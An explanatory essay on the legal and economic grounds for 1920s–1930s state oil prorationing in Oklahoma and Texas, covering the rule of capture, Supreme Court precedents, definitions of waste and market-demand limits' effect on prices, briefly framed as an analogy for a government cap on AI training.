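# Preventing waste or supporting prices: the legal grounds for oil output limits and for an AI training limit

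## Shared oil reservoirs and state limits on production

Prorationing divides a limited total output of oil among the wells or owners able to produce it. Oklahoma and Texas adopted it on a large scale in the late 1920s and early 1930s, when newly found fields could produce far more oil than anyone would buy. Both states came to set the total at about the amount buyers would take. Officials defended the limits as a way to prevent physical waste, which is oil or gas lost or left unrecoverable underground because of how people produce or store it. The limits also helped support the price of oil, and courts mostly upheld them.

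Courts accepted limits on oil production that supported prices as well as preventing waste. Could preventing catastrophe justify a government limit on AI training in the same way? Such a limit would cap the computation used, or the capability reached, in training an AI model. The catastrophic-risk rationale is that the cap would prevent deaths or damage on a very large scale. It would also restrict supply, so some firms might profit from it whatever its purpose. The courts' reasons for accepting oil limits depended heavily on how a reservoir behaves.

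### How a reservoir gives up its oil

Oil lies under pressure in the pores of sandstone and similar rock, usually with natural gas dissolved in it. A well creates a point of low pressure, and the oil moves towards it. Norvell explains in *The History of Oil and Gas Conservation Legislation in Arkansas* (2015) that the push can come from a cap of free gas expanding above the oil, dissolved gas expanding within it, or water rising underneath. Many reservoirs combine these.

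Reservoir pressure falls as producers use it, and they can waste it. If a well flows wide open, gas rushes to the surface without lifting as much oil as it could have. The remaining oil loses the dissolved gas that kept it thin, and water or gas can break through in channels and cut off pockets of oil that no well reaches. In a 1931 case, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated a California estimate that producers ultimately recovered only 10 to 25 percent of the oil in a reservoir, depending on the rock and on how well they used the gas. Once the pressure is gone, producers have to pump the oil, which would have been very expensive in the Oklahoma City field, where the oil lay more than 6,000 feet down.

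When some wells produce a greater share of their capacity than others, oil also moves sideways, draining from the less active wells to the more active ones. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted this finding of fact in *Champlin Refining Co. v. Corporation Commission* (1932), when it approved Oklahoma's limits.

### The rule of capture

Under the rule of capture, a landowner owns whatever oil comes up through wells on that land, even if it flowed from under a neighbour's. Early judges borrowed the rule from the law of groundwater and wild animals, at a time when nobody could tell which part of a reservoir a barrel had come from. A landowner losing oil to the well next door therefore could not sue. The remedy was to drill another well near the boundary, or to "go and do likewise", as a Pennsylvania court put it in a 1907 decision quoted by Norvell.

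Suppose Adams and Brown own equal halves of the land above an oil pool (the figures are invented). If both produce slowly, the pool yields 100,000 barrels and each gets 50,000. If Adams produces as fast as possible while Brown produces slowly, Adams gets 60,000 and Brown 20,000, and the other 20,000 stay in the rock because the pool has lost pressure. If both produce fast, they get 35,000 each. Each owner gets more oil by producing fast, whatever the other does, so both do. Together they get 70,000 barrels instead of 100,000, and each has paid for more wells.

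Owners of a shared oil reservoir have a reason to keep producing even when the price is low. An owner of coal can leave it in the ground and find it there next year, but Brown cannot count on the oil still being there. According to the findings in *Champlin*, operators in new fields who had no outlet for their oil still had to produce to capacity, because otherwise it would drain to neighbours who had one. Before the state limited production, much of Oklahoma's surplus oil went into surface tanks, where seepage, rain, fire and evaporation destroyed a great deal of it.

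The rule had the merit of rewarding people for taking the risk of drilling, but it also encouraged them to drill far too many wells. The East Texas field had an estimated 17,200 wells by 1965, and Norvell cites one expert's opinion that 1,500 could have drained it effectively.

### The glut of 1926 to 1931

In July 1926 a well called Fixico No. 1 struck oil near Seminole, Oklahoma, and began flowing at 6,120 barrels a day. The fields around it turned a national scarcity of oil into a surplus, according to the American Oil & Gas Historical Society's *Greater Seminole Boom*. Drillers found the Oklahoma City field in December 1928. By June 1931 its 746 wells could have produced an estimated 2,987,993 barrels a day, but the pipelines reaching the field could carry only 316,000. Most of the wells belonged to companies with no pipeline or refinery of their own.

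Potential supply also exceeded demand nationally, though by a smaller ratio. In June 1930 the Oklahoma Corporation Commission, which set the state's limits, found that American wells could produce about 4.73 million barrels a day. Imports added 300,000 more. Domestic and export demand together came to 2.8 million.

Drillers discovered the East Texas field in October 1930, and by the following June it was producing over 300,000 barrels a day, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission. On March 5, 1931, the posted price of mid-continent crude, the price buyers publicly offered, fell from $1.07 to $0.67 a barrel. Posted prices in East Texas fell to $0.22 in July, and *Petroleum Developments in Texas during 1931* reports that most of the field's oil sold for much less, some of it for two and a half cents. The Depression was also cutting demand, so the new fields were not the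 only cause of the collapse.

According to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission, desperate operators responded to falling prices by pumping more to recover some of their money, and output passed a million barrels a day that summer. In August, Governor Ross Sterling shut the field and sent in the National Guard.

### Potential, allowable and prorationing

Producers tried voluntary limits before the state imposed its own. The Yates field in West Texas was producing more than 192,000 barrels a day in 1927 without a pipeline. The president of Humble Oil proposed that if operators agreed to limit production, Humble would build a pipeline and carry 30,000 barrels a day. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Oil Wars* says this worked poorly because the agreement looked like price-fixing under the state's antitrust laws and because large companies such as Gulf stayed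 out of it. In principle, a state order avoided both problems.

The potential of a well or field is the amount it could produce in a day if nothing restrained it, and its allowable is the amount it may lawfully produce in a day under a commission's order. Suppose a field has three wells with potentials of 6,000, 4,000 and 2,000 barrels a day, and the commission limits the field to 2,400 barrels a day, a fifth of its total potential. The simplest division gives every well a fifth of its own potential, but commissions also used other formulas, and the choice matters a lot to the owners.

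| Potential of well | Allowable in proportion to potential | Half shared equally, half by potential | Same amount for every well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 4,000 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 600 | 800 |

The middle formula resembles the first prorationing order in Texas, issued in 1928 for the Hendrick field by the state's Railroad Commission, which regulated oil. Within a year of the field's discovery, careless drilling had let in water and made more than half of its wells useless. The commission limited Hendrick to 150,000 barrels a day, about 20 percent of capacity. It divided half of that equally among 40-acre units and the other half according to each unit's share of the field's production. In East Texas, in September 1931, the commission capped every well at 225 barrels. A flat cap is the same whatever a well's acreage or strength, so whoever drills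 more wells gets more oil.

A commission could base the total on the maximum efficient rate, the highest rate at which a reservoir can be produced without reducing the oil finally recovered. Engineers determine that rate. Under market-demand prorationing, the commission instead starts with the amount of oil buyers are expected to take from the state and divides it among fields and then wells. The resulting limit may be well below the maximum efficient rate.

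Oklahoma authorised market-demand limits by statute in 1915. The findings in *Champlin* describe almost continuous orders from August 1, 1927, so Norvell cannot be right that the law went unused until the 1930s. An extract from Bradley's *Oil, Gas, and Government* (1996) on the blog MasterResource lists isolated orders for smaller fields as early as 1915.

### What a restrained producer could claim

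States issued these orders under the police power, a state's general power to regulate for public health, safety and welfare. The Fourteenth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution limits that power by barring states from depriving a person of property without due process of law. A producer could argue that the right to take oil is property and that the order took it without compensation. A producer could also argue that the order was arbitrary, with no reasonable connection to waste or to anything else the state had the power to prevent.

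Producers with an outlet for their oil had the most reason to sue. *Proration in Texas in 1931* reports that in several of the older Texas districts, the operators who ignored the commission's orders or challenged them in court were a few with refinery connections or contracts. In Oklahoma, the Champlin Refining Company likewise had a refinery that could take 15,000 barrels a day, about 470 miles of pipeline, and gas-tight steel tanks, and it could sell everything it produced. The state's orders limited its nine Oklahoma City wells to about 6 percent of their output. Champlin claimed a vested right to the whole natural flow of its wells so long as it caused no physical waste. To decide that claim, a court had to consider more than what happened to Champlin's own oil, and by then it had four precedents to draw on.

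### The precedents from 1900 to 1931

*Ohio Oil Co. v. Indiana* (1900) supplied the basic argument. An 1893 Indiana law forbade anyone to let gas or oil escape from a well for more than two days after striking it. The Ohio Oil Company had drilled five wells for oil and was letting the gas that came up with the oil escape because the company had no use for it. The company told the courts that no known machinery could produce the oil without losing the gas, that the oil was worth far more than the gas, and that the law would destroy its business.

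The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the company, reasoning that its claim failed whether or not landowners own the oil and gas beneath them. If landowners have no property in oil and gas until they bring them to the surface, a law about gas still underground takes nothing from them. If they do have property in the common reservoir, then all of them have it, and the legislature may stop one of them from destroying it. The Court considered the company's complaint about cost to be an objection to the wisdom of the law, not to the state's power to pass it.

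Norvell describes the case as the generally accepted source of the doctrine of correlative rights, under which all owners above one reservoir have a right to a fair chance at its oil and gas, free from a neighbour's wasteful depletion. The opinion also limited the state's power. Indiana's judges had compared oil and gas to wild animals, and a state may ban the hunting of game altogether because game belongs to the public. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend the comparison that far, because only the landowners above a field have the right to take its oil and gas. A state that deprived them of that right absolutely would be taking private property.

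*Lindsley v. Natural Carbonic Gas Co.* (1911) applied the same reasoning to mineral water. At Saratoga Springs, New York, companies pumped large amounts of naturally carbonated water to sell the gas separately, and let much of the water run to waste. The state banned pumping for that purpose from wells drilled into the rock. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban because it left every owner free to tap the common supply and stopped only excessive draining. A shareholder of Natural Carbonic Gas also objected that the law singled out one kind of pumping. The Court replied that such a distinction stands if anyone can reasonably conceive of facts that would justify it, and that the challenger must prove it has no reasonable basis. This was an early form of rational-basis review, a lenient test that upholds an economic law if it could reasonably serve a legitimate public purpose.

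The state's power went furthest in *Walls v. Midland Carbon Co.* (1920). Midland had spent $375,000 on a Wyoming factory that burned natural gas to make carbon black, a pigment for printing ink, and the factory could not be used for anything else. Wyoming then outlawed burning gas for such products without using the heat, if the well was within ten miles of a town or industrial plant. By the company's figures, 1,000 cubic feet of gas yielded 1¾ pounds of carbon black and a fifth of a gallon of gasoline. The state said that the same gas contained 33 to 40 pounds of carbon, and that the wells would be exhausted within three years at the current rate. The company replied that its products sold for more than the gas would as fuel.

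The U.S. Supreme Court held that even if that was true, the state could compare the uses and prefer one to another. This is a much looser idea of waste than Indiana's, because the gas was being used to make a valuable product, not vented into the air. Wyoming condemned the use because it consumed too much of a shared supply for too little result, and the Court accepted that even though the law would ruin an existing investment. Three justices dissented, including Van Devanter, who had written the opinion in *Lindsley*.

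*Bandini Petroleum Co. v. Superior Court* (1931) came closest to involving a limit on oil itself, though it decided the least. California prohibited "the unreasonable waste of natural gas", which its supreme court read as bringing gas to the surface without making full use of its power to lift oil. A trial judge limited how much gas each operator in the Santa Fe Springs field could produce daily. For the companies that appealed, the limits cut gas production from 57,120,000 cubic feet a day to 27,187,000. The companies told the California Court of Appeal (1930) that, because gas lifts oil, their oil production would also have to fall, from 19,554 barrels a day to 10,211 at most.

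The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the statute "upon its face" as a regulation of correlative rights. It did not decide whether these particular limits were fair, or whether a state could restrict production simply because the public has an interest in its natural resources, which the California appeal court had thought doubtful. The statute also concerned gas released without helping to lift oil, whereas Oklahoma was by then telling producers like Champlin to leave oil in the ground because there were not enough buyers for the state's oil as a whole.

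## What counted as waste

Oklahoma could treat oil without a buyer as waste because a 1915 state law defined waste to include it. The same definition covered oil that leaked from tanks and oil that stayed trapped in the rock, so an official could defend one kind of limit with the reasons for another. How fair that was depends on how much of the unsold oil was eventually lost.

### Four meanings of the word

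Loss above ground is the most obvious kind of waste. Norvell lists spills, leaks from equipment, and overflow from earthen pits and open tanks. In the El Dorado and Smackover fields of Arkansas, discovered in 1921 and 1922, operators let millions of barrels of oil escape into Smackover Creek and then the Ouachita River. They also threw away billions of cubic feet of gas because they saw themselves as oil producers and the gas as incidental.

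Underground loss is oil that better methods would have brought up but that stays in the rock because wells have used up the reservoir's pressure or let water or gas cut some of the oil off. Nobody can see this happen. According to Norvell, people in the industry did not generally understand until the late 1920s that output fell because pressure fell. Many operators had earlier believed they had to blow the gas out of a well before it would yield oil, which was close to the worst thing they could do because it lowered the pressure.

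The term "economic waste" never had an agreed meaning. It usually meant the value lost when oil sells into a glut, but Norvell uses it for money spent on wells that a field did not need. *Legal Planning of Petroleum Production*, written in 1933 by the American lawyers Marshall and Meyers, described another loss that could also be called economic waste. Low prices encourage people to burn crude oil in furnaces and to refine it cheaply and inefficiently. Wyoming had made a similar complaint about burning gas to make carbon black. A limit on output does not prevent all of these losses.

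Production beyond market demand differs from the other categories because it need not involve any loss of oil. The surplus can be stored in a good steel tank. It counts as waste only if the legislature defines it as waste, or if it leads to oil being lost in the tank or the reservoir.

### The statutes of Oklahoma, Kansas and California

Oklahoma's legislature put all four meanings into one statute in February 1915. In 1914 the Cushing and Healdton fields were producing far more oil than the pipelines could carry, and the Oklahoma Corporation Commission restricted drilling and production there. Marshall and Meyers record that the commission also used a general antitrust law that year to forbid anyone to buy oil from such fields below a fixed price.

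Section 1 prohibited producing oil in a way that constituted waste. Section 2 prohibited taking oil when nobody would pay its "actual value" at the well. The commission was to calculate that value by taking the average national retail value of the refined products and subtracting the cost of transporting, refining and marketing them, plus a reasonable profit for doing so. To use invented figures, if the products of one barrel sold for $3 and the deductions came to $2, nobody could lawfully produce oil while it sold for less than $1 a barrel. Section 2 in effect set a minimum price, and it applied whether or not any oil leaked, burned or stayed underground. The commission never issued an order under it.

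Section 3 defined waste to include, besides its ordinary meaning, economic waste, underground waste, surface waste and "waste incident to" producing more than transport, marketing facilities or reasonable market demand could absorb. Read strictly, "waste incident to" covers only a loss that comes with overproduction, such as oil evaporating from a pit, and not the overproduction itself. The commission read the Act more broadly, as letting it limit output to market demand. In its orders at the time of *Champlin*, the commission also found that oil would otherwise be wasted, so it did not rely on the broad reading alone.

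Section 4 set out how producers would share a limit whenever a reservoir's full production would involve waste as the Act defined it. Each producer could then take only a share of the oil that the reservoir could yield without waste, equal to its wells' share of the reservoir's total production. Because section 3 mentioned market demand, demand could set the total even in a reservoir that could safely have yielded much more.

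The same section required the commission to prevent unfair taking within a reservoir and unreasonable discrimination between reservoirs. One field might contain several reservoirs at different depths, and wells at Oklahoma City drew on four formations. According to Marshall and Meyers, Oklahoma's supreme court held in February 1933 that the commission could not calculate demand for a whole field and then divide it among wells tapping separate sands.

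The Act did not define its added terms, and in *Champlin* the U.S. Supreme Court found them too vague to justify punishing anyone. The Court thought a ban on "waste" in this sense was no more definite than a command not to operate wells against the public interest. It struck down the section under which the state could seize an offender's wells, but accepted the commission's orders, which specified how much each producer could take.

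Kansas passed a narrower law in 1931. Marshall and Meyers quote its definition, which gave waste its ordinary meaning and also included underground waste, surface waste, waste of gas energy and waste incident to producing oil. The definition did not mention economic waste or market demand, though the Kansas commission apparently based its orders on market demand. Legislators amended the definition in 1933 and 1939, and the version in the Kansas Legislature's code includes economic waste. It also counts production beyond reasonable market demand as waste in itself, without the words "waste incident to", as Texas did from November 1932, so nobody has to show that surplus oil leaks or evaporates. Another section of the code requires the commission to prevent unfair taking "independently of waste", which makes fairness between owners a separate aim.

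California's legislature went further in 1931. Its Act defined waste to include producing oil when current output plus the oil already in storage exceeded current needs and a reasonable reserve. If storage was full, the state might therefore have had to cut production even while buyers were taking every new barrel. The definition also covered physical destruction and "uneconomic use". Voters rejected the Act in a referendum on May 3, 1932, by 1,124,592 votes to 303,417, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 1, Use of Oil and Oil Commission Referendum (May 1932)*.

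Limits continued in California despite the vote. The state still had a law on the ratio of oil to gas that a well could produce, and a voluntary committee kept setting quotas that it openly based on market demand. The vote is also weak evidence of what Californians thought about market demand in particular, because in 1956 they also rejected a measure that defined waste by how much oil good engineering could ultimately recover, as Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 4, California Oil and Gas Conservation Commission Initiative (1956)* records.

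### From surplus oil to lost oil

A strict reading of a definition like Oklahoma's required the state to connect overproduction with some loss of oil. Defenders of prorationing made four arguments for that connection, based on storage, pumping in self-defence, uneven withdrawals and the closing of small wells. Each argument can be right or wrong independently of the others.

The surplus was real but hard to measure. The Oklahoma commission's estimate of what the country could produce rose from 4.73 million barrels a day in June 1930 to 10 million in January 1931. Marshall and Meyers cite a leading petroleum economist who suggested about 14 million. At Oklahoma City, a well's potential came from a four-hour test of its open flow with all adjacent wells shut. Nobody claimed that the great wells could sustain that rate for a full day. But everyone who made an estimate agreed that unrestrained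 output would greatly exceed consumption for several years.

The trial court in *Champlin* found that without limits, unsold oil would inevitably go into earthen storage, because there were too few tanks and buyers already held more oil than they needed. The obvious objection is that the pit causes the loss, so a state could ban earthen pits and open tanks, leave output alone, and let each producer decide whether the oil was worth the cost of a steel tank. Later drafters did treat storage as a separate problem. Norvell shows that the definition of waste in the Interstate Oil and Gas Compact Commission's (IOGCC) *2004 Model Oil and Gas Conservation Act* (2004) lists inefficient storing separately from production beyond demand.

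The state could reply that nobody could have built tanks fast enough. On the official figures, the potential of the Oklahoma City field exceeded its pipeline capacity by nearly 2.7 million barrels a day. The Champlin company's refinery had tanks for about 645,000 barrels, which that surplus would have filled in six hours. Even if the true surplus was a tenth of what the tests showed, the tanks would have been full in less than three days. A strict storage law would therefore have limited production for everyone without tanks or a buyer. It would have stopped the loss above ground, but the oil of owners who had to close their wells would have drained to neighbours who kept producing.

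This is why owners without buyers pumped in self-defence. An opponent of market-demand limits could answer that the problem was unequal access to buyers. A ratable-taking law makes each buyer spread its purchases equally over all the wells in a reservoir, so no owner is left out. Oklahoma had passed one for gas in 1913. *Unit Operation of Oil Pool* (Donoghue, 1931) describes a 1930 Texas pipeline law with the same purpose for oil.

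Ratable-taking laws bind only buyers, so they don't restrain a company that refines the oil from its own wells or an owner who still has empty tanks to fill. A cap on every well restrains both. But if a ratable-taking law worked perfectly, buyers who wanted 40 barrels would take 40, spread fairly among the owners, and the field's output would end up near market demand without a cap. The cap would then matter mainly because it stopped owners from cutting prices to win more sales.

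The best physical reason for setting a limit at market demand is that uneven withdrawals can also trap oil. Suppose a commission lets a field produce all that the reservoir can safely yield, but buyers want only half of that. Wells with buyers will run at their full allowables while the others stand idle. Although the total is safe, the boundary between oil and water may advance unevenly and strand some of the oil. If the allowables add up to what buyers will take, every well has a chance to produce its share. Norvell points out that either kind of prorationing can cause physical waste if buyers do not take ratably from each well.

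Treating wells equally still falls short of good engineering. A well that brings up a lot of gas with each barrel uses up the reservoir's pressure, so a commission ought to cut its output more than its neighbours'. A limit on the gas-to-oil ratio does that directly. Unit operation does more, because one operator runs the whole reservoir and the owners share the proceeds, so nobody gains by draining a neighbour. IOGCC's *Model Statute and Fieldwide Unitization References* gives its main purposes as avoiding unnecessary wells and increasing the amount of oil finally recovered.

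Marshall and Meyers thought prorationing a poor substitute because no such scheme could stop competitive drilling, put wells in the right places, or keep the flow and the gas-to-oil ratio at efficient levels. A flat allowance per well was "a direct invitation to drill", and operators completed more than 5,000 new wells in East Texas in 1932, while limits were in force.

The practical reply was that a commission could order prorationing at once, whereas unit operation needed either agreement or compulsion. Owners distrusted the formulas for dividing the proceeds, and some expected to do better alone. Henry Doherty, who headed a large oil company, had campaigned in the early 1920s for a federal law to compel unit operation, but the industry would not accept federal control. Oklahoma had no compulsory law until 1945. These obstacles explain why states used prorationing, the weaker method, but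 producers could less easily cite them as a defence, because their own resistance had helped to block unit operation.

Defenders of prorationing also worried about old wells that pumped only a few barrels a day. When the price of oil falls below the cost of pumping it, the owner abandons the well. Reopening the well later may cost more than the remaining oil is worth, in which case that oil is never recovered. The Federal Oil Conservation Board, a government advisory body, warned of this in 1932. A committee representing the oil states then proposed a uniform law under which a commission could cut production until the price at least covered the average cost of producing oil from such wells.

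This part of the case works only through price. The rate of flow from a new field has no physical effect on a well in another county, whose owner closes it because the new field has made oil cheap. Marshall and Meyers did not think that this ruled the argument out, but they wanted to know what "average cost" included. A price that covered only operating expenses would keep the pumps running, while one that also covered interest on the investment would protect the owners' capital. They also saw a difficulty in keeping old wells open. A commission would have to hold strong new wells below an efficient rate, and owners in the new fields would then drill more wells to increase their potentials and so their shares.

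The oil left in an abandoned well is still a physical loss, whatever closed the well. Marshall and Meyers accepted that competition between fields could cause this loss even if each field had a single operator, which is why they wanted prorationing as well as unit operation. They did not estimate how much oil would be lost, so it is hard to say how large a cut in output this argument could support.

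### A field that could produce 140

A hypothetical oil field has a potential output of 140,000 barrels a day. Its maximum efficient rate is 80,000, and market demand for its oil is 40,000.

Cutting output from 140 to 80 prevents reservoir damage, because above 80 the wells use up pressure too fast and some of the oil never comes out. The cut would make sense at any oil price, and even if buyers wanted all 140. Oklahoma later wrote this idea into its definition of underground waste, which in Justia's *2014 Oklahoma Statutes* (2014) includes using reservoir energy in ways that unreasonably reduce how much oil can ultimately be recovered.

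The reservoir can already stand an output of 80, so a second cut, from 80 to 40, does not save more oil by protecting its pressure. The second cut is price support unless, without it, the extra 40 would go into pits, owners without buyers would pump in self-defence, buyers would take oil from some wells and ignore others, or cheap oil from this field would force old wells elsewhere to close.

Most of the waste argument for limiting output would be false for a field where one company owned all the land above the reservoir and had plenty of steel tanks. The company would have no neighbour to fear and no reason to drain one side of the reservoir before the other, and it could store its surplus oil safely. The only remaining reason for a limit would be to protect old wells elsewhere, which it could do only by raising the price. Otherwise, the order would merely postpone production. As Marshall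 and Meyers wrote, "Mere delay in production affects price and has no necessary relation to conservation."

Delaying production can even waste oil. Geologists told courts and commissions that a well has a minimum efficient rate as well as a maximum one. If the minimum for the invented field were 50, a limit of 40 would leave oil behind. Marshall and Meyers concluded that a limit set by market demand matched a reservoir's best rate only by coincidence.

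Real commissions had no reliable figure to use in place of the 80. Norvell notes that a reservoir probably has a range of efficient rates rather than a single best one, and in the early 1930s experts on opposite sides gave contradictory evidence about the East Texas field. That uncertainty is a fair reason to set a limit somewhat below an estimate, but not to choose 40, because the amount refiners plan to buy next month is not evidence of how fast a reservoir can be produced efficiently.

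Where a commission applies both kinds of limit, the lower one governs, although Norvell suspects that states did not generally apply them together. So if demand for the invented field rose to 100, the limit would be 80. Something similar happened nationally in the early 1970s, when demand overtook domestic supply and states dropped market-demand prorationing but kept limits based on the maximum efficient rate. The preface to the IOGCC model act also recognises that some states may prefer to omit market-demand prorationing. A state can therefore protect its reservoirs without tying output to demand, though it may then need another way to deal with storage and unequal access to buyers.

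Some fields had no equivalent even to the cut from 140 to 80. Donoghue saw sound engineering principles behind limits in the new, fast-flowing fields of Texas. He found little to say for limits in its older and smaller fields, except that buyers were taking less oil and prorationing shared out the remaining demand. This admission carries some weight because he was writing for an institute of mining engineers and regarded curtailment in Texas as a success.

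### A producer who stores nothing badly and uses every barrel

A careful producer is a harder test of the definitions. Suppose one owner has a quarter of the invented field's potential, 35 out of 140, and a refinery that uses 20 a day. The other owners have the remaining 105 and no refinery. Outside buyers want another 20 a day, so total demand is still 40.

| Thousands of barrels a day | Without a limit | With a limit of 40, shared by potential |
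|---|---|---|
| From the refiner's wells | 20 | 10 |
| From the other owners' wells | 20 | 30 |
| Total from the field | 40 | 40 |

If there is no limit and the other owners produce only what they can sell, the refiner wastes nothing in the ordinary sense. It spills no oil and leaves none in a pit, and the field produces half of what it could without damaging the reservoir. Output also does not exceed market demand, because that demand includes the refinery's needs. Under California's test, whether output exceeded demand would also have depended on how much oil was already in storage. Without a definition of "economic waste", it is impossible to say whether the refiner commits it.

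Section 4 of the Oklahoma Act still limits the refiner. It applies when a reservoir's *full* production would involve waste, and the field could not produce 140 without waste. The refiner may therefore take only a quarter of the 40 that the field can produce without waste, which is 10, but it is taking 20.

The limit does not reduce the field's output. The refiner has to buy the missing 10 from its neighbours to keep its refinery running, which is what Champlin complained of having to do, so the order has changed whose oil the refinery uses. That may well be fair, because without the limit the refiner would produce at 57 percent of its potential and the others at 19 percent, and oil would tend to move towards the refiner's wells. An order that stops this protects correlative rights.

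The same order can be described as a measure against waste only if one considers how the neighbours would respond to the refiner's lawful and tidy production. If they saw their oil draining away, they would produce more than they could sell and put the surplus wherever they could, and oil would be lost from their pits. In *Champlin* the U.S. Supreme Court counted this loss as part of the physical waste that the company's full production would cause, along with the pressure that its own wells would use up.

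The reasoning is sound if the neighbours really would react that way, and under the rule of capture they usually had good reason to. If the state had enforced strict rules on storage, however, they would have lost their oil to the refiner. Depending on the rock, the uneven withdrawals might still have trapped some of the oil. If they did not, the case for the order would rest on fairness, as it can under the present Kansas statute.

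### Whether conservation can be separated from price

Judges had been arguing over whether prorationing mainly prevented waste or mainly raised prices. The lawyers Marshall and Meyers called it "futile" to ask which result was primary, because nobody could separate the effect on price from true conservation.

The amount of oil buyers want depends on its price, so a commission that limits output to demand is also choosing a range of prices, knowingly or not. Price also determines which old wells stay open and whether people use oil carefully. By 1933 estimates of American reserves had been rising for twenty years, and engineers could also recover oil from shale and coal. Marshall and Meyers therefore dismissed the fear of scarcity and took the aim of conservation to be supplying oil at a low cost for as long as practical. On that view, cost is part of the meaning of waste. Even the engineering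 definition that Californians rejected in 1956 referred to the "maximum economic quantity" of oil, since how much is worth recovering depends on what it sells for.

They thought it extremely doubtful that prorationing, as practised until then, had saved an appreciable amount of oil. They wanted compulsory unit operation and control over new drilling, with prorationing in addition to both, and a federal or other public body to protect consumers.

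Their claim is persuasive about a programme as a whole. Any limit that saves a lot of oil will affect its price, so a price effect alone cannot show that a limit was not a conservation measure. But a limit can also raise the price and save nothing, as it would in the field with one owner and good tanks. They concede this in their remark about delay. It therefore still makes sense to ask whether oil would be lost without a particular cut.

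Conserving oil and supporting its price call for opposite policies on imports. In 1926 the Federal Oil Conservation Board feared a shortage and urged American companies to acquire oil fields in Mexico and South America. By 1932 it was recommending a flexible tariff or a partial embargo on foreign oil. Marshall and Meyers pointed out that a board chiefly worried about running out of American oil should have wanted the country to buy as much cheap foreign crude as it could.

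## How limits set by market demand affected oil prices

Marshall and Meyers rejected the supporters' account of market-demand limits, in which a commission measured how much oil the market would take, stopped producers from exceeding that amount, and left the price alone. Supporters called demand a "mere gauge of production", but the way commissions arrived at their figures gives good reason to agree with Marshall and Meyers.

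### From buyers' nominations to a well's allowable

State commissions had two sources for estimating market demand. Buyers of crude told the state commission how much they expected to take from each field in the coming month, amounts known as nominations. The Oil States Advisory Committee, an unofficial body that Texas, Oklahoma, Kansas and New Mexico agreed to form in February 1931, forecast demand for the whole country.

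Forecasters calculated demand for crude from expected gasoline use, without including the price of oil. They first estimated how much gasoline motorists would use, based on vehicle registrations, traffic over toll bridges and travel in national parks. They then worked out how much crude refiners would need to make that much gasoline, and assumed that the rest of each barrel would cover the demand for fuel oil and other products. For example, using invented figures, if motorists were going to use 900,000 barrels of gasoline a day and refiners got 45 barrels of gasoline from every 100 of crude, the country would need 2 million barrels of crude a day.

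The committee divided the national total among the states by what Marshall and Meyers called "horse-trading". A state's market demand was supposed to be the sum of the nominations for its fields, but commissions thought some nominations were too high to be genuine offers. They may have been right, since a refiner who wanted cheap crude had a reason to ask for more than it meant to buy. The commissions adjusted the totals, almost always downwards, and the adjusted totals for a state's fields came to about the quota the committee had agreed for the state.

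For example, buyers might nominate 900,000 barrels a day from a state whose quota is 720,000, including 400,000 from its largest field. If the commission cuts every nomination by a fifth, that field gets 320,000. If the field has 4,000 wells and each gets the same allowance, each well may produce 80 barrels a day.

Defenders of the method said it didn't matter whether officials began their estimate of demand with individual fields or with the nation, because accurate figures would agree. Marshall and Meyers answered that the figures agreed only after officials had adjusted them. The committee could not enforce its quotas, and nearly all the major producing states exceeded them in its second year. Still, officials who cut buyers' requests to fit a negotiated share were doing more than measuring demand.

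The system also gave buyers considerable influence, and they did not always want expensive oil. Large companies that both produced and refined oil preferred a high price and low output when their tanks were full, and a low price and high output when they had room to store more. The Champlin company alleged that six pipeline companies nominated more oil from the Seminole field when prices were high, and let the Oklahoma City field have a bigger share when prices were too low to be "remunerative". A decision in April 1931 fits this allegation but does not prove it. Oil was selling for 63 cents when the state, relying on buyers' testimony, raised Oklahoma City's quota to meet "seasonal demand".

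### Why demand depends on a price

Buyers want more oil when it is cheap, so any figure for demand assumes a price. Suppose buyers will take 720,000 barrels a day from a state at $1 a barrel, 760,000 at 75 cents and 800,000 at 50 cents. If the commission asks for nominations, buyers who answer truthfully will nominate a total of 720,000 when the posted price is $1 and 800,000 when it is 50 cents.

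Once the commission has capped output at 720,000, producers have no extra oil to sell, so nobody needs to cut the price to find a buyer. If business then worsens and buyers would take only 650,000 at $1, producers without a limit would compete for the remaining sales and the price would fall. With a limit, the commission collects the new nominations and lowers the cap to 650,000, so the price can stay at $1 even though the commission never mentions a price. If it also trims the nominations, buyers can't get all the oil they want at the going price and will tend to bid it up.

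Limiting output supports the price only if oil from elsewhere does not replace the lost output, so the states wanted a common forecast and limits on imports. The Texas Railroad Commission also tried to influence the price directly by urging buyers in East Texas, in an open letter of May 1931, to make offers "as near the posted price as possible".

Some defenders replied that demand for crude hardly responds to price, because people drive about as much whatever gasoline costs. If so, a forecaster could estimate demand without considering price. Marshall and Meyers pointed to other uses that do respond. Cheap crude encourages people to burn and refine it wastefully, attracts speculators who store it, and lets exporters compete with low-cost foreign fields.

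Even if the defenders were right about demand, their argument works against them. The less demand responds to price, the easier it is to forecast the quantity, but the more a small cut in output raises the price. For example, if a 10 percent rise in price reduces purchases by only 2 percent, a 5 percent cut in output will raise the price by a quarter or more.

### Prices from July 1931 to January 1933

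Marshall and Meyers listed average posted prices for one grade of mid-continent crude in weeks they considered typical. They printed July 31 before July 24, so one of those dates may be wrong. The table below therefore gives the two July prices together.

| Date | Posted price per barrel | State of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| July 1931 | $0.18 and $0.38 | Many East Texas operators ignore the state's orders, and a federal court rejects them |
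| August 22, 1931 | $0.62 | Troops have closed wells in Oklahoma and the whole East Texas field |
| November 2, 1931 | $0.77 | East Texas has reopened under limits that troops enforce |
| April 1, 1932 | $0.92 | The Railroad Commission is again setting the East Texas limits |
| October 15, 1932 | $1.04 | Illegal production is widespread, and several large buyers refuse to pay the new price |
| December 15, 1932 | $0.69 to $0.88 | Texas closes East Texas again two days later |
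| January 20, 1933 | $0.44 | Large amounts of illegal oil are reaching the market |

National output fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in July 1931 to 2.1 million in the autumn of 1932. Companies also drew down their stocks by nearly 70 million barrels over 1931 and 1932.

The Texas State Library and Archives Commission reports that crude rose "almost overnight" from 2 cents to 85 cents after the Texas order of September 2, 1931. In Marshall and Meyers' price series, about half of the rise had occurred by August 22, before that order. The two accounts probably describe different prices, since 2 cents was the price desperate operators accepted in the field, not the price the main buyers posted.

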